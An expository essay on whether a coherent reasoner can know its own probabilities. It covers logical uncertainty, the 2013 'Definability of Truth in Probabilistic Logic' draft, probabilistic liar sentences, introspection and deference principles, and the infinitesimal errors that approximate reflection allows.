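# Can an agent know its own probabilities? Exact and approximate self-knowledge under logical uncertainty

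## What does it mean to assign a probability to one's own probabilities?

An agent that holds beliefs in degrees can also hold beliefs about those degrees. A mathematician who thinks a conjecture is 70% likely to be true might wonder whether her probability is really 70% or closer to 68%. The answer matters little in everyday life, but it matters a good deal in logic. A language that can describe an agent's probabilities can also express paradoxical claims about them, and an agent that must know its own probabilities exactly runs into a contradiction. Logic, formal epistemology and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers) study what such an agent can consistently believe about itself.

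One line of work on the question starts from a short 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The draft grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), MIRI announced the result as a "loophole" in a theorem about truth that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Understanding the result requires some background in probability and logic.

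### Uncertainty about mathematics

Nobody has computed the 10^100th decimal digit of π, and most people who had to bet on it would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this is odd, since the definition of π fixes the digit and nothing about it is random. Mathematicians have not even proved that the ten digits occur equally often in the long run. People are uncertain about the digit only because they have not done the calculation. This is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about sentences whose truth is settled by logic or computation but which the reasoner has not worked out.

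Mathematicians often have probabilistic beliefs about unproven statements, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and some of these beliefs are quite precise. Yuan notes that before one tries any divisors, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. A few trial divisions will move that figure up or down, even though the reasoner has only thought for longer and observed nothing new.

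Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about claims that can be proved or disproved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows why with the 87,653rd digit of π. Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then "1+1=2 implies φ" is also true. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation of φ, so φ must have probability 0. Either way, a perfect Bayesian can't assign φ the sensible-looking probability of 1/10. The same reasoning gives every theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof.

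The usual defence of those rules is that a reasoner who violates the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money, known as a Dutch book. But Garrabrant and colleagues observe that a bookie can guarantee a loss by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Suppose the bookie has computed some distant digit, found that it is a 3, and sells the reasoner a ten-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. The price looks fair to the reasoner, but she is certain to lose. By this standard, the only safe reasoner is a logically omniscient one, which already believes every consequence of its beliefs.

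### Coherent assignments

The 2013 draft nevertheless concerns omniscient reasoners of this sort. This idealisation is useful because if a reasoner that has finished all its deductions still cannot know its own probabilities, a shortage of computing time is not the explanation.

The definition of such a reasoner starts with a formal language and a theory T in that language, which is a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic. T can be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, or ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A model of T is a collection of objects, together with an interpretation of every symbol, that makes all of T's axioms true. Each sentence is either true or false in a given model. Theorems of T are true in all of its models, while sentences that T can neither prove nor refute are true in some and false in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's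 *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that, by the first of these theorems, any consistent axiomatic theory with enough arithmetic has such sentences.

A coherent assignment spreads a total weight of 1 over the models and gives each sentence the combined weight of the models in which it is true:

P(φ) = μ({M : M ⊨ φ})

Here μ is the probability measure that weights the models, and M ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the model M. An agent that accepts T puts all its weight on models of T.

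Yuan gives the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an example of something a coherent agent can be unsure about. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. An agent might put weight 0.9 on models in which the consistency statement holds and 0.1 on the rest. If it came to accept the statement, it would discard the other models and scale up the remaining weights to sum to 1. This uncertainty is real, but it is about which model is the true system of natural numbers. The agent cannot be unsure about the digits of π in this way, because all the models agree on them.

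The second definition does without models. It counts a function P from sentences to numbers in [0,1] as coherent if it obeys three axioms:

- P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ), for any sentences φ and ψ
- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a tautology
- P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction

The first axiom splits the probability of φ between the case where ψ also holds and the case where it does not.

These axioms, as printed in the draft, are slightly too weak. Commenters on a detailed exposition, *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, tried to derive P(p∧q) = P(q∧p) and got stuck, because the axioms give no way to swap the order of two sentences. One of them traced the gap to the draft's own proof and concluded that the proof needs a further axiom, that logically equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. (Yuan's version of the axioms includes this.) Adding it makes the axiom about contradictions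 redundant. If φ is a contradiction, then φ∧φ and φ∧¬φ are both equivalent to φ, so the first axiom becomes P(φ) = P(φ) + P(φ), which means P(φ) = 0. The restriction to numbers in [0,1] is also needed, since a weight of 2 on one model and −1 on another would satisfy every equation above without being a probability in any ordinary sense.

With that repair, the two definitions pick out the same functions. The first implies the second because the models in which φ is true divide into those in which ψ is true and those in which it is false, and the weights add up. For the converse, the *Walkthrough* sets out the draft's construction, which builds a theory at random by going through all the sentences in some fixed order. Whenever the theory so far leaves a sentence φ open, a biased coin toss adds φ with probability P(φ | the theory so far) and ¬φ otherwise. The finished theory decides every sentence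 and never contradicts itself, so it has a model, and the chance that it contains a given φ is exactly P(φ). The coin tosses therefore supply the weighting over models that the first definition requires. Garrabrant and colleagues credit this notion of coherence to the logician Haim Gaifman, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) extends his approach to higher-order logic, which allows functions to take other functions as inputs.

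### A language that mentions the agent's own probabilities

Nothing so far lets the agent think about itself, because sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, while the agent's beliefs are about sentences, which are strings of symbols. Gödel's coding turns these strings into numbers. It assigns a number to each symbol, then combines the numbers for a sequence of symbols into a single number. The details hardly matter as long as a mechanical procedure can convert strings to numbers and back. In one scheme, "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, and these numbers become the exponents of successive primes, so the sentence 0=0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the exponents 1, 2, 1, and hence the sentence.

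We write 'φ', in quotation marks, for the numeral that names the code of φ. With these codes, arithmetic can express facts about sentences, such as that one sentence is the negation of another, or that a list of sentences is a proof.

The draft then adds one function symbol to the language. This symbol, also written P, takes the code of a sentence and returns a number, which is meant to be the agent's own probability for that sentence. The enlarged language contains sentences such as P('φ') > 1/2. Those sentences have codes too, so the language also contains sentences about how probable the agent finds them, and so on. Much of formal epistemology avoids such sentences by applying probability only to claims that do not mention probability.

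The same letter now stands for two quite different things. Outer P is the agent's actual probability function, a mathematical object that assigns numbers to sentences. Inner P is a symbol inside the language, and it always comes with a quoted sentence. In the formula

P(P('φ') = 1) = 0

the first P is outer and the second is inner. Read in full: the agent gives probability 0 to the claim that its probability for φ is 1.

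The inner P is only a symbol, so its interpretation can vary between models, just as the truth of an undecided sentence can. For example, a toy agent might spread its probability over three models.

| Model | Weight | Is φ true? | Value of inner P('φ') |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0.5 | yes | 0.7 |
| M₂ | 0.3 | no | 0.69 |
| M₃ | 0.2 | yes | 0.1 |

The agent's actual probability for φ is the combined weight of M₁ and M₃, so outer P(φ) = 0.7. But the agent assigns only 0.5 to the claim that P('φ') equals 0.7. It assigns 0.8 to the claim that P('φ') is above 0.6, and the remaining 0.2 to a value that is badly wrong.

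Coherence does not require an agent's beliefs about its own probabilities to be accurate. The axioms of T never mention the new symbol, so they are compatible with any interpretation of it. The *Walkthrough* gives the extreme case, in which P(φ) = 1 while P(P('φ') = 1) = 0. For example, suppose φ is 1+1=2 and all the weight is on models in which inner P takes the value 0.2 at 'φ'. The agent is coherent and believes every theorem of T, yet it is certain both that 1+1=2 and that it assigns 1+1=2 a probability of only 0.2.

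So self-knowledge has to be a separate requirement, a rule that ties inner P to outer P. Philosophers have long wanted rules like this. Garrabrant and colleagues trace one to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who proposed that a good reasoner who knows something should also know that she knows it. It is hard to find a version for probabilities that an agent can satisfy, given what logicians know about languages that can describe themselves.

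### Self-reference, truth and proof

For any formula A(x) that expresses a property of sentences, where x stands for the code of a sentence, the diagonal lemma gives a mechanical way to construct a sentence D for which the theory proves D ↔ A('D'). D is therefore true exactly when it has the property. The lemma guarantees that D and A('D') have the same truth value but not that they have the same meaning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on the common gloss that D "says of itself" that it has the property. For arguments about probability, the shared truth value is enough. Once inner P is in the language, "has probability below p" is an expressible property, so the lemma yields the probabilistic liar, a sentence G that is equivalent to P('G') < p and defeats exact self-knowledge.

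Tarski proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a formula Tr(x) that defines truth for its own language, meaning one for which the theory proves Tr('A') ↔ A for every sentence A. Truth for that language has to be defined in a separate one. Some logicians have responded with a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate for those below it. Others let certain sentences be neither true nor false. The *Walkthrough* presents probability as a third option that is more informative than the second, because too many interesting sentences end up "undefined" along with the paradoxes, and a number between 0 and 1 still gives some information about them.

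Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs. Anyone who trusts a theory T will accept, for any sentence Q, that if T proves Q then Q is true. The theorem shows that T itself proves "if Q is provable then Q" only when it already proves Q, assuming that the language expresses provability in the standard way. A consistent T does not prove 0=1, so it cannot prove "if 0=1 is provable then 0=1", which amounts to the statement that T is consistent. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove, for every Q, that if it proves Q then Q is true. This is a problem for a program deciding whether to trust successors that reason as it does. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the 2013 draft, gives this problem as the motive for the work.

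A formula that gets even one sentence wrong does not define truth. But an agent's estimate of its own probability may be off by only a small amount, so we can ask how closely inner P can match outer P.

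## Why can an agent not know its own probabilities exactly?

An agent with perfect self-knowledge would be certain of every true claim about the value of its own probabilities, and of no false ones. This requirement is exact introspection. For claims that place a probability inside an interval, it amounts to the following condition, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

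The left-to-right direction of the condition makes the agent certain of any interval that contains its probability for φ, and the right-to-left direction stops it from being certain of an interval that doesn't. The agent that is certain that 1+1=2, and also certain that it gives 1+1=2 a probability of 0.2, violates both directions.

The requirement looks modest, since the agent only has to report numbers that it already has. But no coherent agent can meet it.

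### The contradiction

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G for which the theory T proves

G ↔ P('G') < 1

so G is true exactly when the agent is less than certain of G. The *Walkthrough* derives the contradiction in a few lines:

1. P(G) = P(P('G') < 1), because T proves the two sentences equivalent and a coherent agent gives equivalent sentences the same probability.
2. Suppose that P(G) < 1. Then P(P('G') < 1) = 1, by exact introspection read from left to right.
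3. By line 1, P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition. Since no probability is above 1, P(G) must be exactly 1.
4. By line 1 again, P(P('G') < 1) = 1. The agent is certain that it is not certain of G.
5. Then P(G) < 1, by exact introspection read from right to left. This contradicts line 3.

(The claim P('G') < 1 has no lower bound, but −1 will do for a. Exact introspection already makes the agent certain that its probability for G lies between −1 and 2.)

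Line 2 uses one direction of the condition, and line 5 uses the other. The 2013 draft instead proposes approximate introspection, which keeps only the direction used in line 2, so line 5 no longer follows.

The same thing happens with the sentence "you give this sentence a probability below 30%". Let G now be equivalent to P('G') < 0.3, and suppose the agent gives G a probability of 0.2 and knows it. Then it is certain that P('G') is below 0.3, so it is certain of G and should give it a probability of 1. But if it gives G a probability of 1 and knows it, it is certain that G is false and should give it 0. If it gives G a probability of 0 and knows it, it is again certain of G, because 0 is below 0.3, and should give it 1.

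No probability for G is stable if the agent knows it exactly. If the value is below 0.3, the agent must be certain that G is true, so its probability moves to 1. At any other value, including 0.3 itself, which is not below 0.3, the agent must be certain that G is false, so its probability moves to 0.

The 30% argument requires slightly more than the condition on intervals. It needs an agent that knows the exact value of P('G'), or at least knows whether that value is below 0.3. If P(G) = 0.3, the condition makes the agent certain that P('G') lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.3, but not certain whether it is below 0.3. An agent that gave P('G') < 0.3 a probability of 0.3 would satisfy every instance of the condition for G. The argument with a threshold of 1 doesn't need the extra knowledge, because an agent exactly at that threshold is certain of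 a falsehood about itself.

The introspection principle in Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) includes the extra demand. If the agent's probability for φ is at least r, the agent is certain that it is, and if it is below r, the agent is certain that it is below r. Campbell-Moore then takes a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below 1/2. If the agent's probability for this sentence is at least 1/2, the agent is certain of that, so it is certain that the sentence is false and must give it probability 0. If the probability is below 1/2, the agent is certain of that too, so it must give the sentence probability 1. Both cases are contradictory.

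### What each premise contributes

The argument has three premises: the agent is coherent, its language can express G, and it satisfies exact introspection.

The argument uses only two requirements of coherence. The agent must give provably equivalent sentences the same probability, and it must give probability 0 to any sentence it is certain is false. An incoherent agent could violate the first requirement by giving G a probability of 0.2 and the equivalent sentence P('G') < 0.3 a probability of 1.

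The agent's language contains G, and arithmetic proves that G is equivalent to a claim about G's own probability. An agent therefore can't refuse to believe the equivalence without doubting arithmetic. Such a refusal has some appeal in everyday cases. Campbell-Moore adapts one from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence, and she can't fake a lack of confidence. She will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that a rational person in Alice's position should never come to believe this about herself, since she would be accepting that her own opinion on the matter points to the opposite of the truth.

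The other two premises conflict only when exact introspection is added. Without it, an agent could give the 30% sentence a probability of 0.6 by putting 0.6 of its weight on models where P('G') is 0.1 and the rest on models where P('G') is 0.5. This agent is coherent and understands G, but it is wrong about its own probability for G. One can try to keep exact introspection by giving up coherence or part of the language, but either choice has drawbacks.

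### Introspection as an axiom

So far we have asked, from outside the agent, whether its probabilities could match its beliefs about them. We can also ask which principles about its own probabilities an agent could reason from. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) study this question in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, using an axiomatic theory called RKf, for "Reflexive Kolmogorov Finite". The name refers to Andrey Kolmogorov, the mathematician who gave probability its standard axioms.

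RKf contains a theory of the rational numbers and a symbol for the agent's probabilities. Since RKf is written entirely in the agent's language, every probability in it is an inner one. Its axioms give each sentence at most one probability, between 0 and 1. They set the probability of ¬φ to 1 minus that of φ, and the probability of "φ or ψ" to the sum of the probabilities of φ and ψ minus that of "φ and ψ". Purely mathematical sentences get probability 1 exactly when they are true. A rule called necessitation allows P('φ') = 1 to be inferred from a proof of φ.

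The reason for necessitation is that Kolmogorov's axioms give necessary truths probability 1, and whatever follows from mathematics and the laws of rational probability is presumably necessary. The rule applies to sentences about probability as well as to sentences about numbers. In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed that a similar rule for knowledge, "whatever is proved is known", leads to a contradiction when combined with "whatever is known is true". Their argument does not carry over to probability, because one can be certain of something false. Cieśliński and colleagues leave out any general rule that what has probability 1 is true, and they prove that RKf is consistent. They also try adding countable additivity, which extends the addition law to infinitely many cases. The resulting theory proves of each natural number that it has a certain property, but also proves that some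 number lacks it. They consider this almost as bad as a contradiction, so they prefer RKf.

Consider what happens if we add positive introspection to RKf:

If P('φ') = 1, then P('P('φ') = 1') = 1.

In words, if the agent is certain of φ, it is certain that it is certain of φ. A short proof shows that this leads to a contradiction.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ for which RKf proves that λ holds if and only if P('λ') is not 1.
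2. RKf therefore proves "if P('λ') = 1, then ¬λ". By necessitation, the agent is certain of this conditional.
3. In RKf, an agent that is certain of a conditional and of its first half is also certain of its second half. So if the agent is certain that P('λ') = 1, it is certain of ¬λ.
4. By positive introspection, if P('λ') = 1, the agent is certain that P('λ') = 1.
5. By lines 3 and 4, if P('λ') = 1, then P('¬λ') = 1. But these two probabilities must sum to 1, so P('λ') is not 1.
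6. By line 1, λ is true. RKf has now proved λ.
7. By necessitation, P('λ') = 1, which contradicts line 5.

Cieśliński and colleagues find that negative introspection and its converse fail in a similar way. Each lets RKf prove either λ or its negation, and necessitation then produces a contradiction. Only the converse of positive introspection can be kept.

| Principle | In words | What it implies about λ | Can it be an axiom? |
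|---|---|---|---|
| Positive introspection | If certain of φ, then certain of being certain | λ is true | No |
| Negative introspection | If not certain of φ, then certain of not being certain | λ is false | No |
| Converse of negative introspection | If certain of not being certain of φ, then not certain | λ is true | No |
| Converse of positive introspection | If certain of being certain of φ, then certain | P('λ') is not 0 | Yes |

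The surviving principle does not settle λ. An agent that gives probability 1 to everything it believes, 0 to everything it disbelieves and 1/2 to the rest shows that the principle is consistent.

We may not want the surviving principle, though. In *On the pure logic of justified belief*, Schuster and Horsten (2022) obtain the same pattern of results for justified belief, but they doubt the one principle that survives. They imagine someone with a long proof of a theorem, which she and her colleagues have checked several times without noticing a subtle mistake. She seems justified in believing that she has a justification for the theorem, but because of the mistake she doesn't have one.

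Schuster and Horsten also address the worry that these results apply only to idealized reasoners. Each of their proofs takes at most five applications of necessitation or of the rule that justified belief carries over from premises to conclusions, and an ordinary person could carry out that reasoning. So although the coherent agents of the 2013 draft are logically omniscient, their omniscience doesn't cause the problem.

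### True but not an axiom

Cieśliński and colleagues qualify their result about positive introspection. Line 7 of the proof applies necessitation to λ, which line 6 proved using positive introspection. This step is legitimate only if positive introspection is an axiom, so the result leaves open the possibility that some model of RKf makes positive introspection true of every sentence.

In a model like that, the agent would always be certain of its own certainties, but it would not be certain that this always holds. It could give λ a probability of 1/2. λ would then be true, since its probability is not 1, and positive introspection would not apply to it, since the agent isn't certain of it. The contradiction appears only when the agent can use the principle to derive λ.

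Exact introspection still fails despite the caveat. In the argument about G with a threshold of 1, line 2 used negative introspection and line 5 used its converse, and neither had to be an axiom. So no coherent agent can satisfy both, whether or not it knows that it does. The same holds for positive and negative introspection, by Campbell-Moore's argument with the threshold moved from 1/2 to 1. RKf adds that negative introspection, its converse and positive introspection are each inconsistent on their own once the agent can reason from them.

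### Deferring to one's own probabilities

A natural retreat is to stop asking the agent to know its probabilities and ask only that it defer to them. Suppose the agent is unsure whether its probability for φ is 0.6 or 0.7. It can still say how probable φ would be on the assumption that the answer is 0.7, and 0.7 seems the only reasonable reply. The general rule is

P(φ | P('φ') = r) = r

whenever the agent gives P('φ') = r a probability other than 0. The bar means "given that".

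This rule comes from a better-known principle about the future. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that my probability for φ today, conditional on my probability for φ tomorrow being r, should be r. The proposal has well-known counterexamples. If I expect to take a drug tomorrow that will convince me I can fly, I shouldn't defer to what I will think then. The same-time version avoids this problem because it involves only my present opinions, and van Fraassen called it "uncontroversial".

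Cieśliński and colleagues show that the rule can't be added to RKf either. Take λ again, which is equivalent to P('λ') < 1, so its negation is equivalent to P('λ') = 1. If the agent gave P('λ') = 1 a positive probability, the rule would require λ to have probability 1 given P('λ') = 1. But λ is false given P('λ') = 1, so its conditional probability is 0. The agent must therefore give P('λ') = 1 probability 0, and so give ¬λ probability 0 and λ probability 1. RKf with the rule added thus proves that P('λ') = 1. By necessitation, the agent must also give P('λ') = 1 probability 1, which contradicts the probability of 0 derived above.

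That proof relies on necessitation, so someone could reply that the deference rule might be true of an agent that cannot reason from it. Campbell-Moore's argument blocks this reply for a version of the rule with a threshold. In this version, an agent defers to an "expert", which may be another agent, its future self or its current self. The agent's probability for φ is at least 1/2 conditional on the expert's being at least 1/2, and below 1/2 conditional on the expert's being below 1/2.

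Let π be equivalent to the claim that the expert's probability for π is not at least 1/2. If the deferring agent gives π positive probability, then its probability for π given π is 1. By the equivalence, this is also its probability for π given that the expert's is not at least 1/2, which deference requires to be below 1/2. If the agent gives π probability 0, then its probability for π given ¬π is 0. This is also its probability for π given that the expert's is at least 1/2, which deference requires to be at least 1/2. So no coherent agent can defer in this way to anyone whose probabilities its language can describe, whatever principles the agent accepts. The argument also covers deference to objective chance, the subject of David Lewis's Principal Principle.

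Replacing the exact value with an interval doesn't help if the interval includes its endpoints. Cieśliński and colleagues use Campbell-Moore's theorem against the closed-interval rule that an agent's probability, conditional on the expert's probability being in [a, b], should also be in [a, b]. For an agent deferring to its present self, the argument about λ already shows that this rule fails, because the argument uses only the value 1, and [1, 1] is a closed interval.

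The failure also affects van Fraassen's principle about the future. Suppose the agent's probabilities will stay the same until tomorrow because no new evidence is coming in. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that an agent governed by RKf and van Fraassen's principle can't be certain that its probabilities will stay the same. If it were, deferring to tomorrow's probabilities would amount to deferring to today's, and λ would cause the same problem as before.

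### A paradox from a much weaker principle

Deference to one's own probabilities is one case of deference to rational opinion. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and Rational Reflection is the principle that, given that the rational credence in A is r, the rational credence in A is r:

Cr(A | Cr(A) = r) = r

Many philosophers already reject this principle on other grounds, so they might not be troubled by a paradox that depends on it. Elga objects that learning what the rational credence in A was is itself evidence, which may bear on A and so change that credence.

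But hardly any of it is needed, as Schechter shows in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*. He keeps only the case where r is 0. Elga's objection doesn't touch this case, because new evidence with a positive prior probability can never lift a credence off 0 by the usual rule for updating. In standard probability theory the restricted principle is equivalent to

Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0

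so it is irrational to give any credence at all to "A is true, and the rational credence in A is zero". This resembles G. E. Moore's famous example of the oddity of saying "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Schuster and Horsten find that the corresponding principle for justified belief is inconsistent with their basic theory too.

Let L be a sentence provably equivalent to Cr(L) = 0. The paradox then runs as follows:

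1. By the principle, Cr(L and Cr(L) = 0) = 0.
2. Since Cr(L) = 0 is equivalent to L, Cr(L and L) = 0.
3. So Cr(L) = 0.
4. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L.
5. A rational agent gives some credence to what has been proved, so Cr(L) is not 0, which contradicts line 3.

The argument does not assume that the agent knows its own credences. By comparison, Schechter notes, introspection principles with a threshold of 1/2 require a thinker to discriminate perfectly between credences above and below 1/2. The argument also uses very little logic. Many proposed solutions to the liar paradox give up the law that every sentence is either true or false, or the practice of refuting a claim by deriving a contradiction from it. Schechter points out that his argument uses neither, only simple facts about "and", such as that "L and L" is equivalent to L.

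Schechter also gives a version of the argument in which any claim X, however absurd, gets rational credence 1. Let C be equivalent to the claim that C has the same rational credence as "C and X". A related principle, equivalent to the one above in standard probability theory, implies that C and "C and X" do have the same rational credence. That conclusion is equivalent to C, so C is proved and gets credence 1. "C and X" must then have credence 1 as well, and so must X. Even someone who accepts a contradiction about L would therefore still have to explain why rational agents aren't certain of everything.

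The step most open to objection is line 5, which plays the same role as necessitation does in RKf. One could say that the principle is true but that a rational agent need not believe what follows from it. Schechter answers that defenders of such principles usually regard them as something like conceptual truths, which should be usable in proofs. He also shows, for a slightly longer form of the argument, that the agent doesn't have to accept the principle outright. The agent only has to give the instance about L some credence above 0, because L follows from that instance and so must also have credence above 0. To reject this step, a defender has to hold that the instance is true but that a rational agent gives it zero credence.

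## What does the approximate version say, and can any agent satisfy it?

The paradoxes of the last section all require an agent to be right at an exact value, such as 0, 1/2 or 1. In their 2013 draft, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász allow a margin. Their principle, approximate introspection, applies to every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

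The approximate version is called the reflection principle. It requires an agent whose probability for φ is 0.7 to be certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.69999 and 0.70001, and in every other interval around 0.7 with rational endpoints. The agent doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

"Every sentence" includes sentences that mention the agent's own probabilities, and the principle would be trivial without them. A reader noticed in the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the draft stated its main theorem only for sentences of the original language. An agent could satisfy that version using only the probabilities 0 and 1. The proof already covered the enlarged language, which includes sentences about the agent's probabilities, so only the theorem's statement had to change. In the enlarged language 0 and 1 are not enough,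 because a probabilistic liar with a threshold of 0.5 rules out both.

### The companion principle

An agent can't satisfy the principle by being certain of every interval claim, even though the principle only ever requires it to be certain of more things. Inner P is a function symbol, so in any one model it has one value for each sentence. An agent that is certain that P('φ') lies between 0.6 and 0.8 must therefore give probability 0 to P('φ') lying between 0.1 and 0.2.

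This gives the principle a second half, which one of the authors pointed out in reply:

if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b

If the agent gives any positive probability to the claim that a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, then P(φ) must lie in that interval too. To see why, suppose that P(φ) < a. Then −1 < P(φ) < a, so by approximate introspection the agent is certain that P('φ') < a, and it must give the claim probability 0. The same argument works if P(φ) > b.

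By the companion principle, if the agent assigns even a one-in-a-million chance to its probability for φ being from 0.4 to 0.5, then its probability for φ is in that range. Taking a and b to be the same number r, we find that the agent can give positive probability to P('φ') = r only if r is the true value. The toy agent with three models, from the first section, violates this principle. Its actual probability for φ was 0.7, but it gave probability 0.3 to the value 0.69 and probability 0.2 to the value 0.1. Approximate introspection forbids both errors, even though 0.69 is off by only 0.01.

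### The 30% sentence again

As before, let G be equivalent to P('G') < 0.3. If P(G) were below 0.3, an agent with approximate introspection would be certain of this and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must equal 0.3.

If the agent gives G probability 0.3, it need not be certain whether that probability is below 0.3, since every interval around 0.3 includes values on both sides. The claim that P('G') is below 0.3 is equivalent to G, so the agent gives that claim probability 0.3 too, and gives probability 0.7 to the claim that P('G') is 0.3 or more. It is still certain that P('G') lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001.

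In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky describes the agent's attitude as "about a 30% chance that I'm a tiny bit under 0.3 probability", with a 70% chance of being a tiny bit over. The principle also lets some or all of that 70% fall on exactly 0.3, where G is still false. As the *Walkthrough* notes, the argument works for any threshold p above 0 and up to 1. The agent's probability for the liar sentence always equals p.

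The liar is also why the inequalities have to be strict. Suppose the principle included the endpoints, so that whenever a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b the agent is certain that a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b. The argument above would still rule out every value of P(G) except 0.3. But 0.3 lies in the interval from 0.3 to 0.3, so the agent would be certain that its probability for G is exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that G is false, which makes P(G) 0 instead of 0.3. Banning zero-width intervals doesn't help, because 0.3 is also in the intervals from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 0.4, and an agent that is certain its probability lies in both is certain that it is 0.3. When a reader asked whether closed intervals might allow the implication to run in both directions, one of the authors replied that the group had tried them "a fair bit" without luck.

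The companion principle has non-strict inequalities for the same reason. If the agent is certain that a < P('φ') < b, it follows only that a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, so the true value may equal a or b. In the comments, readers and authors described the result as a tiny surplus in one direction and a tiny shortage in the other. The agent may be certain of strict inequalities about itself that are false, and it may fail to be certain of non-strict ones that are true. The 30% sentence is an example of the shortage, since P(G) ≥ 0.3 is true but the agent assigns this claim a probability of only 0.7.

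### An error smaller than any fraction

The sentence G that refuted exact introspection, which is equivalent to P('G') < 1, is an example of the surplus. The first half of the refutation still works, so P(G) = 1 and the agent is certain that it is less than certain of G.

Under exact introspection this was a contradiction, but under the approximate version it is only a very small mistake. P(G) is above 0.9, so the agent is certain that P('G') is above 0.9. In the same way, it is certain that P('G') is above 1 − 1/n for every positive whole number n. The agent also believes that P('G') is below 1, so it believes that its probability for G falls short of 1 by an amount that is positive but smaller than every 1/n. Such an amount is called an infinitesimal, and no real number is one.

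The agent with the 30% sentence has a similar belief. Assume that the theory T treats probabilities as ordinary real numbers. T then proves that if P('G') is below 0.3, it is below 0.3 by at least 1/n for some positive whole number n. So the agent must give these two claims the same probability:

P(there is an n with P('G') < 0.3 − 1/n) = P(P('G') < 0.3) = 0.3

But suppose n is 1000. The agent's actual probability for G is 0.3, which is above 0.299, so the agent is certain that P('G') is above 0.299. It therefore gives probability 0 to P('G') < 0.3 − 1/1000. The same is true for every other n we could write down, even though the agent gives probability 0.3 to the claim that P('G') < 0.3 − 1/n for some n.

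This is coherent because T has a wide range of models. A non-standard model of arithmetic contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus further numbers that obey the same axioms but are larger than every ordinary whole number. If N is one of these further numbers, then 1/N is an infinitesimal. In the models to which the agent assigns its weight of 0.3, some such n exists, but every such n is non-standard.

With the threshold at 1, the result applies to all of the agent's models rather than 30% of them. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any coherent agent with approximate introspection gives probability 0 to the standard models, in which the whole numbers are the ordinary ones and inner P corresponds to some ordinary real-valued function. For each n, the agent is certain that P('G') lies between 1 − 1/n and 1. Countably many claims that each have probability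 1 also have probability 1 together, so the agent puts all its weight on models in which P('G') is below 1 but above every 1 − 1/n. This is impossible in a standard model.

The step from each claim to all of them together uses countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many incompatible cases add up. The same post shows that the infinitesimals depend on this rule. If the weights over models only have to add up for finitely many cases, an agent can satisfy a version of the principle with all its weight on standard models. This is like a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, where each ticket has probability 0 but some ticket is certain to win. The weight of 0.3 can then be on standard models in which P('G') is below 0.3 by 1/n for some ordinary whole number n, even though each particular n gets weight 0.

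A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives a convenient way to picture the countably additive case using non-standard analysis, the branch of mathematics that works with infinitesimals. In non-standard analysis, every number that is not infinitely large has a "standard part", the one real number infinitesimally close to it. The agent is always certain that its probabilities lie between −1 and 2, so each value of inner P has a standard part. Outer P(φ) is the standard part of inner P('φ') in all the agent's models, except perhaps for a set of weight 0. The value of inner P('φ') can therefore differ between these models, but only by an infinitesimal amount.

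The picture also helps with Schechter's paradox, which used a sentence L equivalent to the claim that the rational credence in L is 0. If an agent with approximate introspection gave L a probability above 0, it would be certain that it did, and so certain that L is false. Its probability for L must therefore be 0. But then it is certain that L is false, and so certain that it gives L a positive probability, which it also knows is below every 1/n. So L describes the agent correctly, yet the agent gives L no credence, which is what Schechter's line 5 forbids. We can prove L from outside the agent, but the agent can't reproduce the proof because it is wrong about its own credence by an infinitesimal. According to the *Walkthrough*, the agent also can't be certain of approximate introspection as a general claim about itself, although it is certain of each true interval claim.

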